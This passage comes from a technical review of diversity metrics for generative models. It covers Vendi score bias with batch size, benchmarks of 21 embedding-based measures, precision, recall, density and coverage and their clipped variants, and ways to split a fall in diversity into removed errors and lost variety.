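If a model produces one of two completely dissimilar pictures with equal probability, its true Vendi score is 2, but small batches score lower on average. A batch of one always scores 1. Two draws differ half the time, so batches of two average 1.5. The average is 1.67 for three draws and 1.75 for four, and it approaches 2 only as the batch grows.

Farnia and colleagues prove that, for any model, the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the number of outputs rises. Their proof removes one output at random from a batch of n + 1. The log score is the entropy of a matrix averaged over the outputs, and averaging this matrix over all possible removals gives back the matrix of the full batch. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. The log score of the full batch is therefore at least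 as high as the average log score of the smaller batches.

Diversity scores can be compared only between batches of equal size. If a quality filter discards half of a base model's outputs, the remaining batch will tend to score lower simply because it is smaller, so the researcher needs to draw and filter more outputs until the sizes match.

The expected mean pairwise distance is the same for any batch of two or more outputs (0.5 in the two-picture example). This is an advantage over RKE, which depends on batch size partly because its average includes each output's perfect similarity to itself.

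Equal sample sizes make a comparison fair but do not remove the bias, which is larger for more varied sources. Farnia and colleagues drew up to 20,000 samples from lists of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 equally likely values, and the effective number they computed fell further short of the true value as the list got longer. Small batches can therefore hide much of the difference between a varied model and a narrow one. For example, a batch of five cannot score above 5, even if the model can produce thousands of ideas.

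Photographs need very large batches for the score to level off. In several standard image collections, Farnia and colleagues found that the score was still rising at 20,000 images, about the most for which they could compute it exactly. However, repeated batches of the same size give similar scores, so the underestimate is systematic and comparing batches of equal size can still be reliable.

### Generated images score below real ones

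Farnia and colleagues compared pretrained image generators with real photographs, using equal batch sizes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the real images had a Vendi score of 2,534, while the six generators scored between 1,655 and 2,280. On a collection of faces, the real images scored 513 and the best generator scored 344. On bedrooms, the real images scored 275 and the best generator scored 239.

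Farnia and colleagues found the same pattern with four encoders: two versions of DINO, which learns from images without labels; CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and Inception, which learns to sort photographs into categories. With each one, the real images were at least as diverse as the generated ones. The researchers call the real images test data in some places and training data in others, so it is unclear whether every comparison used images that the generators had never seen.

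Real photographs contain no generation errors, yet they score higher, so error removal cannot explain this gap. The generators must be missing some of the variety of good images. The comparison does not show how much of that loss comes from steps that improve quality, because it compares finished generators with real photographs rather than with their own earlier versions.

Farnia and colleagues suggest that limited training data contribute to the shortfall in generators' diversity. A finite training set has a lower expected diversity score than the population it comes from, so a generator that imitates the set would also score lower. As evidence, they trained StyleGAN-XL on different amounts of ImageNet. Its Vendi score was 2,203 with the full dataset, 1,432 with half of it and 255 with a tenth.

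That experiment shows that smaller training sets lead to less varied generators, but the drop is too large for the statistical argument alone to explain. A tenth of ImageNet is about 100,000 images. If a generator only reproduced those images at random, 20,000 draws would contain about 18,000 different images, and their diversity should be close to that of the real data. Most of the loss must therefore come from how the network learns from a small set.

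The choice of order also affects which generator ranks as most diverse. On ImageNet, a latent diffusion model had the highest RKE of the six generators, at 34.1, but came fifth on the Vendi score. ADM, another diffusion model, had the highest Vendi score but came fourth on RKE. Whether one model counts as more diverse than another can therefore depend on how much weight the score gives to rare images.

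### A test of 21 measures

Many other scores exist, and researchers often adopt one without checking that it responds to the kind of diversity they care about. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) compares 21 of them using EmbDivBench, a benchmark it introduces. The benchmark separates three components of diversity. Variety is the number of categories in a dataset, balance is how evenly the items are spread over the categories, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. In a set of metaphors for time that uses rivers and calligraphers, adding a glacier increases variety, and making the numbers of rivers and calligraphers more equal increases balance. In a set that uses rivers and streams, replacing the streams with calligraphers increases disparity.

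For each component, Su and colleagues built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only that component changed. In the variety sequence, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50. In the balance sequence, 50 categories went from very uneven to equal in size. In the disparity sequence, the number of broader groups containing the 50 categories rose from 10 to 50, so the categories became more spread out. A good measure should put the five datasets in the right order. The researchers scored this by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and −1 for a reversed one, and averaged it over five random versions of each sequence.

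The test first used artificial vectors, whose categories were controlled exactly, and then sentences from Wikipedia, categorized by article topic. On the artificial vectors, six of the 21 measures, including the Vendi score, RKE and mean pairwise distance, averaged at least 0.9 on every component with little variation between runs. No measure met that standard on the Wikipedia sentences.

Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and computes an entropy from it, performed best on the sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88. Cluster Inertia, based on the distance from each item to the centre of its cluster, reached 0.85. Chamfer distance, the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, reached 0.82, and the ordinary Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in research on text, had roughly half the correlation on the sentences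 that it had on the artificial vectors. Vendi, RKE and Graph Entropy consistently beat it on all three components in both tests.

The formula for mean distance suggests why it measures variety poorly. If categories are completely dissimilar, increasing their number from 40 to 50 raises the mean distance from 0.975 to only 0.98. In real text, some topics are further apart than others, and those differences could easily affect the mean by more than 0.005. With completely dissimilar categories, the Vendi score would rise from 40 to 50.

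Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance altogether. When no single component matters most, they recommend Graph Entropy first and the ordinary Vendi score second. For variety, they suggest either Chamfer distance or the total length of the shortest network connecting all the embeddings, which they also suggest for disparity. No measure responded to only one component, so a change in any one of these scores is not enough to tell whether a model has lost categories, become less balanced or drawn its categories closer together.

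The advice should be applied with care to a small batch from a generative model. Chamfer distance is 0 for two pairs of identical outputs, because every output has an exact copy, but 0.25 for three identical outputs and one outlier. It therefore ranks the two batches in the opposite order from the Vendi score and mean distance. Exact copies hardly matter in a set of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, but a tuned model may produce them often. The benchmark also uses human-written text, so it does not test how the measures respond to broken outputs.

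### How much depends on the encoder?

A diversity score can only reflect differences that the encoder represents. When Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with an encoder trained to recognize writing style instead of meaning, the measures could no longer detect changes in semantic diversity.

Results also vary somewhat between encoders designed to capture meaning. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM, the small text encoder used for the main results. It did reasonably well on both with one larger encoder, and was strong on balance but weak on variety with another. The case against mean pairwise distance is therefore less general than the recommendation suggests, though it still holds for MiniLM, which is widely used.

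The choice of encoder affects the level of a score even more than it affects the ranking. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, studied systems in which several copies of a language model criticize and revise each other's answers. They computed Vendi scores for batches of five answers with five different encoders. The same answers from the highest-scoring method scored 3.04 with one encoder and 1.86 with another. The ranking of the six methods changed much less. Rankings from the other encoders had an average correlation of 0.93 with the main encoder's ranking, and the same method came first with every encoder.

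Such different levels can arise from differences in similarity. Answers to one prompt share a topic, so an encoder may give even quite different answers a high similarity. If five answers all have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, their Vendi score is 2.9, and if the similarity is 0.8, the score is 1.9. The score counts distinct ideas only if the encoder gives unrelated ideas a similarity of 0. A score of 2 is meaningful mainly in comparison with other scores from the same encoder and batch size.

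Close rankings can change with the encoder. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents write research proposals under five forms of collaboration. Their figures show that a second encoder narrowly reversed the order of two forms, although they report that the order of all five was unchanged. A hierarchical group scored 6.08 and a group without assigned roles 5.57 with the main encoder, but they scored 4.13 and 4.14 with the second. The most and least diverse forms stayed the same.

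### Do people agree with the scores?

When people judge which of two batches is more diverse, their answer depends on what they look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, tested this with images whose differences they had chosen. One set of flower images showed roses in eight colours, another showed eight kinds of red flower, and a third varied both kind and colour. The first set is more diverse than the second if the question is about colour.

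When the researchers did not name the attribute, people gave the intended answer 30% of the time for sets of four images and 27% for sets of eight, which is about chance level. Naming the attribute raised these figures to 83% and 53%. Asking people to count the different values of the attribute before comparing the sets raised the figure for eight images to 78%.

Albuquerque and colleagues used the counting method to compare five image generators on 86 pairs of a subject and an attribute, such as an apple and its colour. They collected 24,591 judgements, including those from the pilot studies. The raters agreed closely, so the instructions had made the question clear.

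When people judged one set more diverse than the other, the Vendi score matched their choice about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to about 80% when people had counted at least five more values in one set than in the other. With every encoder, a small difference in Vendi scores was only a weak sign that people considered two sets equally diverse.

Part of the disagreement arises because the question is about one attribute, while the encoder responds to everything in the picture. If eight apples are all red but lie on eight different tables, a general image encoder may give the set a high diversity score. Albuquerque and colleagues tried to focus the embeddings by giving some encoders a question about the attribute along with each image, but this made no consistent difference. Asking where the Eiffel Tower is worked about as well, which suggests that the text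 had little effect on the embeddings. On the comparisons with a clear difference, image-only encoders did best, including Inception, which is good at recognizing near-identical pictures, the most obvious form of low diversity.

One alternative to embeddings is to show pairs of image sets to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that takes both images and text, and ask it to count the values of the named attribute. Gemini was more accurate than the human raters on the sets with known answers, but someone still has to decide which attribute matters.

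Agreement with human judgement looks higher for text. Chen and colleagues asked five doctoral students in AI which of two sets of research proposals contained the more diverse ideas. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of comparisons, and mean pairwise distance in 81%. This is direct evidence for the Vendi score and is consistent with EmbDivBench. But each student judged only 100 comparisons, so the six-point difference could partly be chance. Mean pairwise distance did well enough here that its weakness on Wikipedia topics may matter less for small sets of model outputs.

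Nguyen and colleagues report a similar figure, 88% agreement between people and the Vendi score on 40 prompts, but it is much weaker evidence. They compared ordinary debate between agents with a version designed to preserve variety. People found the new version more diverse on 35 of the 40 prompts, and its Vendi score was higher on 38. With rates this high, the two measures would agree on about 84% of prompts even if their results on individual prompts were unrelated. The study confirms that both measures favour the same method overall, but it provides little evidence about whether they agree on a particular prompt.

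These studies also tested the scores mostly on outputs of acceptable quality. Chen and colleagues had their students check that every set of proposals was coherent, on topic and plausible, and all passed. Albuquerque and colleagues checked that three of their generators followed prompts equally well. The agreement figures therefore do not apply to comparisons between an error-prone base model and its tuned version, where one batch may contain many more broken outputs than the other.

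## How do precision and recall tell bad samples from missing variety?

Diversity scores computed from a model's outputs alone cannot show whether the model has stopped producing errors or good answers. Comparing the outputs with real examples can help, because the real examples show which kinds of variety a good model should have. Researchers first made such comparisons for image generators and later for language models.

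### One distance for two faults

The most widely used comparison is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The researcher embeds real and generated images with the Inception network and summarizes each set by the mean of its embeddings and their spread around that mean. FID is a distance between the two summaries, so lower is better. If an embedding had only one coordinate, the formula would be

`FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²`

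Suppose the real images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the images from two generators also follow bell curves centred on 0. The first generator has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it misses most of the rarer kinds of image. The second has a standard deviation of 1.5, so it spans the whole range, but about one in 22 of its images lies more than 3 units from the centre, compared with one in 370 real images. Both generators have an FID of 0.25, even though the first lacks variety and the second produces too many odd images.

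A generator can also get a good FID score when most of the variety is missing from its samples. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) reports this for pictures of lemons and broccoli from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. Real pictures of lemons are much alike, so a generator can leave out many of them and still produce samples close to the real set.

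### A sphere around every sample

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the single distance with two scores. They embed equal numbers of real and generated images, normally 50,000 of each, and draw a sphere around each real embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Together, these spheres approximate the region real images occupy. Spheres drawn the same way around the generated embeddings approximate the region the generator can reach.

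Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one real sphere. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one generated sphere. A larger k makes the spheres bigger and raises both scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 after trying several datasets and generators, and *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which describes an image generator, still uses that value.

In a one-dimensional example with k = 1, let the real values be 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. Each is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so the "spheres" are intervals that together cover 0 to 4 and 6 to 9, including the endpoints.

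| Generator | Values | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 7, 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Narrow | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Narrow with two errors | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 12, 12.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The narrow generator's intervals cover 1 to 4, so they contain three of the five real values. In the last row, 12 and 12.5 lie outside every real interval, which lowers precision. If the model produced 3 and 3.5 instead, precision would rise to 1.0 but recall would stay at 0.6.

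For the metaphors about time in the first section, precision and recall can be measured against a large collection of human metaphors. Precision should rise if tuning removes the garbled answers, and recall should fall if it also removes the metaphors involving glaciers and calligraphers.

### The StyleGAN experiments

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested their scores on generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators at the time. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into an image. Unusual lists tend to give worse images, so developers often truncate the input, sampling only from near the centre of its distribution. In one version, they multiply each list's distance from the average list by a factor ψ. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every list becomes the average one, so the generator produces essentially the same image every time.

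The researchers compared four setups of StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of faces, with different amounts of truncation and training.

| Setup | Generated faces | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good but very similar | High | Low | Poor |
| B | Slightly worse, more varied | Somewhat lower | Higher | About the same as D |
| C | More varied still, some distorted | Lower | Higher still | Best |
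| D | Varied, nearly all poor | Much lower | Similar to C | About the same as B |

B and D had almost the same FID, although B produced good faces and nearly all of D's were broken. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues could not name an application for which D would be the better choice. When they compared versions of StyleGAN with different training settings, those with high recall again had better FIDs than those with high precision.

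They then varied the truncation of a single generator. At ψ = 0, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed the truncation, precision fell and recall rose, as expected if truncation trades variety for quality.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' results also suggest why bad samples and missing variety are hard to separate in practice. They ranked 1,000 StyleGAN faces by a realism score, which measures how close a generated image is to the real ones. The lowest-ranked faces often had hats, microphones or objects in front of them, and the highest-ranked had less varied backgrounds and accessories. They suspect that StyleGAN could not draw the hats and other objects well. If so, discarding its broken faces would remove most of its hats but few good pictures of hats. But the realism score also ignores the more unusual half of the real images, those with the largest spheres, so a good picture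 of an unusual hat could rank low too.

### Removing errors can lower recall

Recall has a serious fault here because it can fall when an error is removed, even if the model loses no real variety. Suppose the narrow generator in the example produces 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and a stray error at 12. The nearest generated value to 12 is 3, so the interval around 12 has a radius of 9 and runs from 3 to 21. That interval contains the real values 7 and 8, and recall is 1.0. If the developer corrects the error and the model produces 3.5 instead, recall falls to 0.6, even though the model never produced anything near 7 or 8.

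Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, measured this effect in StyleGAN's images of celebrities and bedrooms. They set aside the most isolated generated images, one for every ten others, and found that these were more distorted and stranger in content than the rest. Adding them back raised recall by more than 11% for the celebrities and 15% for the bedrooms. Discarding them would therefore cut recall by about 10% and 13%, respectively.

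Some of the isolated images may have been good and unusual, so part of the gain in recall may have been real. But coverage, an alternative score described below, rose by less than 2% when the same images were added, which suggests that most of the gain was spurious. Truncation also removes outlying images, so the StyleGAN sweep probably overstates the variety lost at moderate settings.

Recall can also be well below 1 when no variety is missing. When Naeem and colleagues drew both the "real" and the "generated" samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67.

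### Problems with the real examples

Outliers in the real data inflate precision in the same way. If the example had a sixth real value at 20, that value's interval would run from 8 to 32, and the errors at 12 and 12.5 would count as realistic. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023) point out in *TopP&R* that the usual scores assume clean real data, but actual datasets contain mislabelled items and other faults. Such faults also affect recall. If the reference set includes blurry photographs, a model loses recall when it stops producing blurry pictures.

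Precision can also be low even when a model's samples are good, if the reference set lacks samples of that kind. In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) used news articles about world affairs and sport as the reference, then scored a second set in which half the articles were about business or science and technology. Precision was low, and the researchers describe the second set as lacking quality, although it consisted of ordinary news articles, as the reference did. The articles on new topics are errors only if the task is to imitate the reference rather than to write good journalism.

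Precision therefore measures resemblance to the reference set, and it indicates quality only if that set contains nearly everything good and few bad samples. This condition is hard to meet for a fine-tuned model, because developers often tune a model to make its outputs differ from the average of its training data.

### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements that use only the spheres around real examples, because real data usually have fewer outliers than generated data. Density is the average number of these spheres that contain a generated sample, divided by k. Coverage is the share of real examples whose sphere contains at least one generated sample.

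| Generator | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Narrow | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Narrow with two errors | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Narrow with one stray error | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Coverage is 0.6 for all three narrow generators, so the stray error no longer hides the missing values. Density is less satisfactory because it can exceed 1 even when some samples are wrong. A generator that gets two values in five wrong scores 1.4 because its other values lie where several real intervals overlap.

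Coverage also has a predictable value for a perfect model. If we sort all the other samples, real and generated, by their distance from one real example, that example's sphere contains no generated sample only if the k nearest samples are all real. When both sets have the same size and come from the same distribution, each of those k samples has about a 1/2 chance of being real. The expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 1/2^k. For k = 5, which Naeem and colleagues recommend, this is about 0.97.

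A weakness of coverage is that removing errors increases it, which could hide a simultaneous loss of good outputs. Suppose half of a model's outputs are noise that falls in no real sphere, and the other half match the real data perfectly. About two thirds of the samples near a real example are then real, so by the same reasoning the expected coverage is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 0.87. If the developer removes the noise and draws enough new samples to keep the batch the same size, coverage rises to 0.97.

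### Clipping the extremes

Density can still be far too high when the real data contain outliers. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) compared 13 generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. An older model called RESFLOW had the highest density, 2.47. Of the 50,000 spheres around real images, 48,373 contained none of RESFLOW's images, but four contained more than 10,000 each. The photographs at the centres of those four showed a ship against nearly uniform grey, a cat on something of its own colour, a horse that seemed to have two legs and a toy ship on a stand.

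Their replacement, Clipped Density, limits the radius of the sphere around each real image to the median radius, and each generated sample's contribution to 1. It then divides the result by the score the real images get when compared with each other, and caps it at 1. RESFLOW's score falls to 0.00. For the four generators in the table above, Clipped Density equals precision.

Capping the radius shrinks the spheres around the half of the real examples with the most distant neighbours, so a good but rare output is more likely to count as a failure. The published scores suggest that real ImageNet photographs average only about 0.39 before the final division. Salvy and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can outscore the real photographs by avoiding the sparser regions. A model could therefore raise its Clipped Density by narrowing its output, without producing fewer broken images.

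Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in the sphere around each real sample, up to a maximum of k, then adjusts the total so that it falls linearly as the share of bad samples rises. A perfect model scores 1, and the same model with half its outputs replaced by noise scores 0.5. This makes the score easier to interpret, and Salvy and colleagues use it to judge whether a generator is good enough for medical images. But it also makes the score unsuitable for separating errors from lost variety, since removing the noise doubles the score without adding any variety.

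StyleGAN's bedroom images showed a similar pattern. Moving from no truncation to ψ = 0.7 raised both Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, because the generator put more samples in the crowded regions. Clipped Coverage fell only at ψ = 0.5, when many real images no longer had any generated images near them.

The underlying disagreement is about how a diversity score should rate a generator that covers all the real data but places most of its samples elsewhere. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, accept either a high score, because nothing is missing, or a low one, because few samples resemble common real examples. A researcher needs the first kind of score to tell whether filtering removed errors or reduced variety, because the second kind counts errors as missing variety.

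### Outputs that become rare without disappearing

Recall depends on which regions a generator reaches and hardly at all on how often. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed this by replacing a random subset of StyleGAN's inputs with the average input. The generator then repeated one good face many times, but recall rose slightly because the remaining faces were further apart, which enlarged the spheres used to compute recall. Naeem and colleagues started with ten equally common clusters and gradually moved the generated samples into one of them. Recall did not reflect the change until that cluster held 90% of the samples, while coverage fell steadily.

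Preference tuning mostly makes outputs rarer and seldom makes them impossible, so this fault matters here. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, note that precision and recall can both be 1 for two very different distributions, provided that they include the same outputs. They favour computing a whole curve of precision and recall values instead. With p(y) as the probability of an output in the real data and q(y) as its probability under the model, each value of a number λ gives one point on the curve:

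`precision at λ = Σ min( λ p(y), q(y) )`

`recall at λ = Σ min( p(y), q(y)/λ )`

At λ = 0.5, an output counts fully towards recall if the model produces it at least half as often as it appears in the real data. At λ = 2, an output counts fully towards precision if the model produces it at most twice as often as it appears in the real data. The four-output model from the second section shows the benefit if we treat its good outputs A, B and C, in their original proportions, as the real data.

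| | Ordinary precision | Ordinary recall | Precision at λ = 2 | Recall at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| D cut off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reward optimum, b = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The last two models are equally good by the ordinary scores, but the curve shows that the reward optimum has also lost variety, because B has become rare.

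For images and text, p and q are unknown, and estimating them is much harder than drawing spheres. Sykes and colleagues prove an error bound for one way of estimating the curve, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers still mostly use the ordinary precision and recall pair, which is also easier to report.

### How many simple tests do the scores pass?

Räisä and colleagues argue that all current scores of this kind are flawed. They tested six pairs of scores, including precision with recall and density with coverage, on artificial data for which they knew how a good score should behave. They checked each score against 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Density did best among the quality scores, passing 18, while precision passed 11. No diversity score passed more than coverage, which passed 13, and recall passed 9.

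All twelve scores failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension but matched in many others, because the large difference is only a small part of the total distance. A picture of a person with six fingers may be such a case, since nearly everything else is normal. All six diversity scores also failed a test in which the real data formed two clusters and the generated data formed one broad cluster spanning both.

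Another test used two high-dimensional cubes that overlapped by 20%, so both precision and recall should have been 0.2. No score came close to 0.2, and the scores kept changing as the sample size grew. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these scores can't establish whether a model is good, although they may help decide which of two models is better.

Räisä and colleagues argue that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. This is their reply to the objection that artificial data are unlike photographs, and it is reasonable. They accept that an imperfect score can still be useful. However, counting how many criteria a score passes is a crude way to judge it, because many of the criteria have little to do with any particular comparison.

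The tests most relevant to separating errors from lost variety involve outliers and disappearing clusters. Probabilistic recall, a 2023 variant, passed the basic version of all of them. It gives every generated sample a sphere of the same size, so a stray error cannot have an enormous one, and membership in a sphere fades from its centre to its edge. It also stays high when a generator covers the real data but scatters widely, as the comparison requires. But it isn't fully reliable either. When Salvy and colleagues replaced equal shares of the real and generated images with noise, the score drifted, although it should have stayed the same.

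When Salvy and colleagues tested their own scores on the same benchmark, Clipped Density passed 19 criteria and Clipped Coverage passed 14, each one more than the best earlier score of its kind. They dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. Two narrowly missed the threshold of 0.95, at 0.947 and 0.941. In the other two, the score fell when the generator added clusters absent from the real data, which they consider correct.

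### Precision and recall for language models

Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted the original sphere method to text. They embedded 4,000 human and 4,000 generated texts with the language model GPT-2, simplified the embeddings and used k = 4. In their main test, models continued ten words taken from a web page. The instruction-tuned versions of the language models Llama 2 and Mistral had higher precision and lower recall than the pretrained versions.

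This pattern fits a mix of fewer errors and lost variety, but the size of the drop in recall is hard to interpret. Pretrained models produce more stray text, which enlarges the spheres, so some of their extra recall may be spurious. Le Bronnec and colleagues list sensitivity to outliers as a limitation but don't measure its effect on the comparison. They checked the scores against GPT-3.5's ratings instead of human ratings.

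In a second test, the models wrote short biographies in the style of Wikipedia. The tuned models' recall rose considerably when the prompt contained more example biographies, but it stayed below the pretrained models' recall. The tuned models could therefore still produce some of the variety missing from their usual answers.

Verine and colleagues used precision and recall to study temperature, a setting that makes a language model's choices more random as it increases. Higher temperatures always spread out the output distribution, but on stories and programming problems they barely raised recall and eventually lowered it. Most of the added variety was text unlike anything in the reference data. A score that doesn't use reference data could have counted that text as diversity.

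They also changed the training method to favour recall. For one story-writing model, recall rose from 4.4% to 26.9% while precision fell from 83.3% to 57.1%. The gain in recall is open to the same doubt as the pretrained models' advantage, because a model that writes more bad stories may also have larger spheres.

For programming problems, tests can replace the spheres. Verine and colleagues use pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, as precision and the difference between pass@100 and pass@1 as recall. Because of the subtraction, removing errors looks like losing variety. If a model's pass@1 improves from 10% to 30% while its pass@100 stays at 50%, this recall halves from 40 points to 20, although the model is still just as likely to solve a problem in a hundred attempts.

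## How can a fall in diversity be divided into errors removed and variety lost?

A researcher who can test each output for quality can trace a fall in diversity without real examples. The test sorts the outputs into good and bad, and the overall diversity score depends on how common each group is and how far apart its members are. This explains exactly why the score fell, but it does not give a single figure for how much of the fall was lost variety.

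### Good pairs, bad pairs and mixed pairs

Suppose a share g of a model's outputs for some prompt is good. Two independent draws are both good with probability g² and both bad with probability (1 − g)². With probability 2g(1 − g), one is good and the other is bad. Let Dgg be the mean distance between two good outputs, Dbb the mean distance between two bad ones, and Dgb the mean distance between a good one and a bad one. The mean pairwise distance D is the average over the three cases:

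`D = g² × Dgg + 2g(1−g) × Dgb + (1−g)² × Dbb`

For a finite batch, the formula is exact if the actual shares of pairs replace the probabilities. For example, 16 outputs make 120 pairs. If eight of the outputs are good, 28 pairs contain two good outputs, 28 contain two bad ones and 64 contain one of each.

Suppose a base model is right half the time, with a Dgg of 0.20, a Dgb of 0.45 and a Dbb of 0.60. Its good outputs are fairly similar, and its errors are more varied.

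| | g | Dgg | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| Fewer errors, good outputs unchanged | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Fewer errors, good outputs half as varied | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.135 |

In the second row, D has fallen by 47% although the good outputs are as varied as before. Pairs that include at least one error contribute 0.375 of the base model's diversity of 0.425, so fixing errors can reduce diversity a lot.

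Removing errors that are all alike raises the score instead, and the rise can hide a loss of variety among the good outputs. If 90% of a model's outputs are the same refusal, Dbb is 0 and D is only 0.083, with the other distances as before. If g then rises to 0.95 while the good outputs become more alike, halving Dgg, D still rises to 0.133.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so averaging g over prompts before applying it can give the wrong D. In this example, a model that is right half the time on every prompt has a D of 0.425. A model that is always right on half of the prompts and always wrong on the others has the same average g, but its average D is 0.40 because it never produces a mixed pair.

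### The split depends on the order

Suppose tuning takes the model from the first row of the table to the last, so D falls from 0.425 to 0.135. One way to divide the fall is to change one quantity at a time.

If Dgg falls first, while g is still 0.5, only a quarter of pairs consist of two good outputs, so halving Dgg lowers D by 0.025, or 9% of the total fall. If g rises first, 90% of pairs consist of two good outputs by the time Dgg falls, so halving Dgg lowers D by 0.090, or 31% of the total.

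Neither order is more correct, because tuning changed both quantities together. Alone, the rise in g would have produced 69% of the fall, and the drop in Dgg would have produced 9%. The remaining 22% happened only because both changed, and there is no basis in the data for assigning it to either one.

A researcher can settle the division by convention. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) uses a symmetrical convention for a related problem, in which pairs of mathematical solutions either share an approach or differ in approach. It splits a change in mean distance into parts from same-approach pairs, different-approach pairs and the changing mix of the two, using weights averaged over the two versions of the model. This kind of split showed that a training method called DIVER had restored textual diversity mainly by adding variation within the same approach, and much less by adding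 new approaches. With averaged weights, narrowing explains 20% of the fall in the example above. The parts add up exactly, but the 20% depends on the choice of weights.

The choice of diversity score also matters. The twenty metaphors about time in the first section included ten garbled answers, eight rivers, one glacier and one calligrapher. Suppose the tuned model gives twenty rivers, and every kind of answer counts as completely different from every other.

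| Score | Before | After | Narrowing's share, counted first | Narrowing's share, counted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.85 | 0 | 10% | 42% |
| Vendi score | 8.7 | 1 | 31% | 12% |
| Logarithm of the Vendi score | 2.16 | 0 | 15% | 30% |

The order has the opposite effect on the Vendi score. The score multiplies the contributions of the two groups, so losing the glacier and the calligrapher lowers it more while the ten garbled answers are still present. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the loss from narrowing again looks larger when narrowing comes last.

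A statement such as "a third of the lost diversity was narrowing" therefore means little without the score and the order. The change in Dgg does not depend on how the fall in D is divided. In the first example, Dgg fell by half, from 0.20 to 0.10.

### The ratio used by Karouzos and colleagues

Karouzos and colleagues used a simpler calculation on six tasks with checkable answers. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt and computed the mean pairwise distance twice, once for all the outputs and once for the correct ones alone. In the notation used here, these are D and Dgg. They then asked how much of the fall in D persisted among the correct outputs:

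`ratio = (fall in Dgg) / (fall in D)`

For the running example, the ratio is 0.10/0.29, or 34%. This is more than narrowing's share under either order, because the ratio counts the fall in Dgg in full, whereas D weights it by g².

The ratio is therefore not a true share. If g stays at 0.5 and only Dgg falls, from 0.20 to 0.10, the whole loss is narrowing, so a true share would be 100%. But D falls by 0.025, which makes the ratio 400%. In the example with the refusals, D rises while Dgg falls, so the ratio is negative.

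The ratio works best when the tuned model is almost always right. If its g is 1, its D and Dgg are the same, and the ratio equals narrowing's share when narrowing comes last. The Think model is close to this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it was right 93% of the time, but not on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, where it was right 44% of the time. On MBPP, the proper weight for the change in Dgg is the average of g² over the problems, which must lie between 0.19 and 0.44.

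The method of averaging also affects the result. Karouzos and colleagues report that 38% of the fall on MBPP persisted among correct outputs, but their average distances give 62% for the Instruct model and 65% for Think. The discrepancy may come from how they averaged over prompts or models, since an average of many ratios can differ a good deal from the ratio of two averages. Without those details, the average distances are easier to interpret than the percentage.

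### Scores that combine quality and variety

Another approach is to include quality in the diversity score, so that errors don't raise it. Shypula and colleagues call their version effective semantic diversity. They tested it on 108 open-ended programming tasks, drawing 32 programs per task. Each task describes a function's inputs without stating what the function should compute. They count a program as valid if it runs without errors and returns a result for every test input, and they treat two programs as having the same meaning if they return the same results for all of those inputs.

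The count form of the score is the number of different meanings among the valid outputs, divided by the total number of outputs. If 20 of 32 programs are valid and those 20 do five different things, the score is 5/32, or about 0.16.

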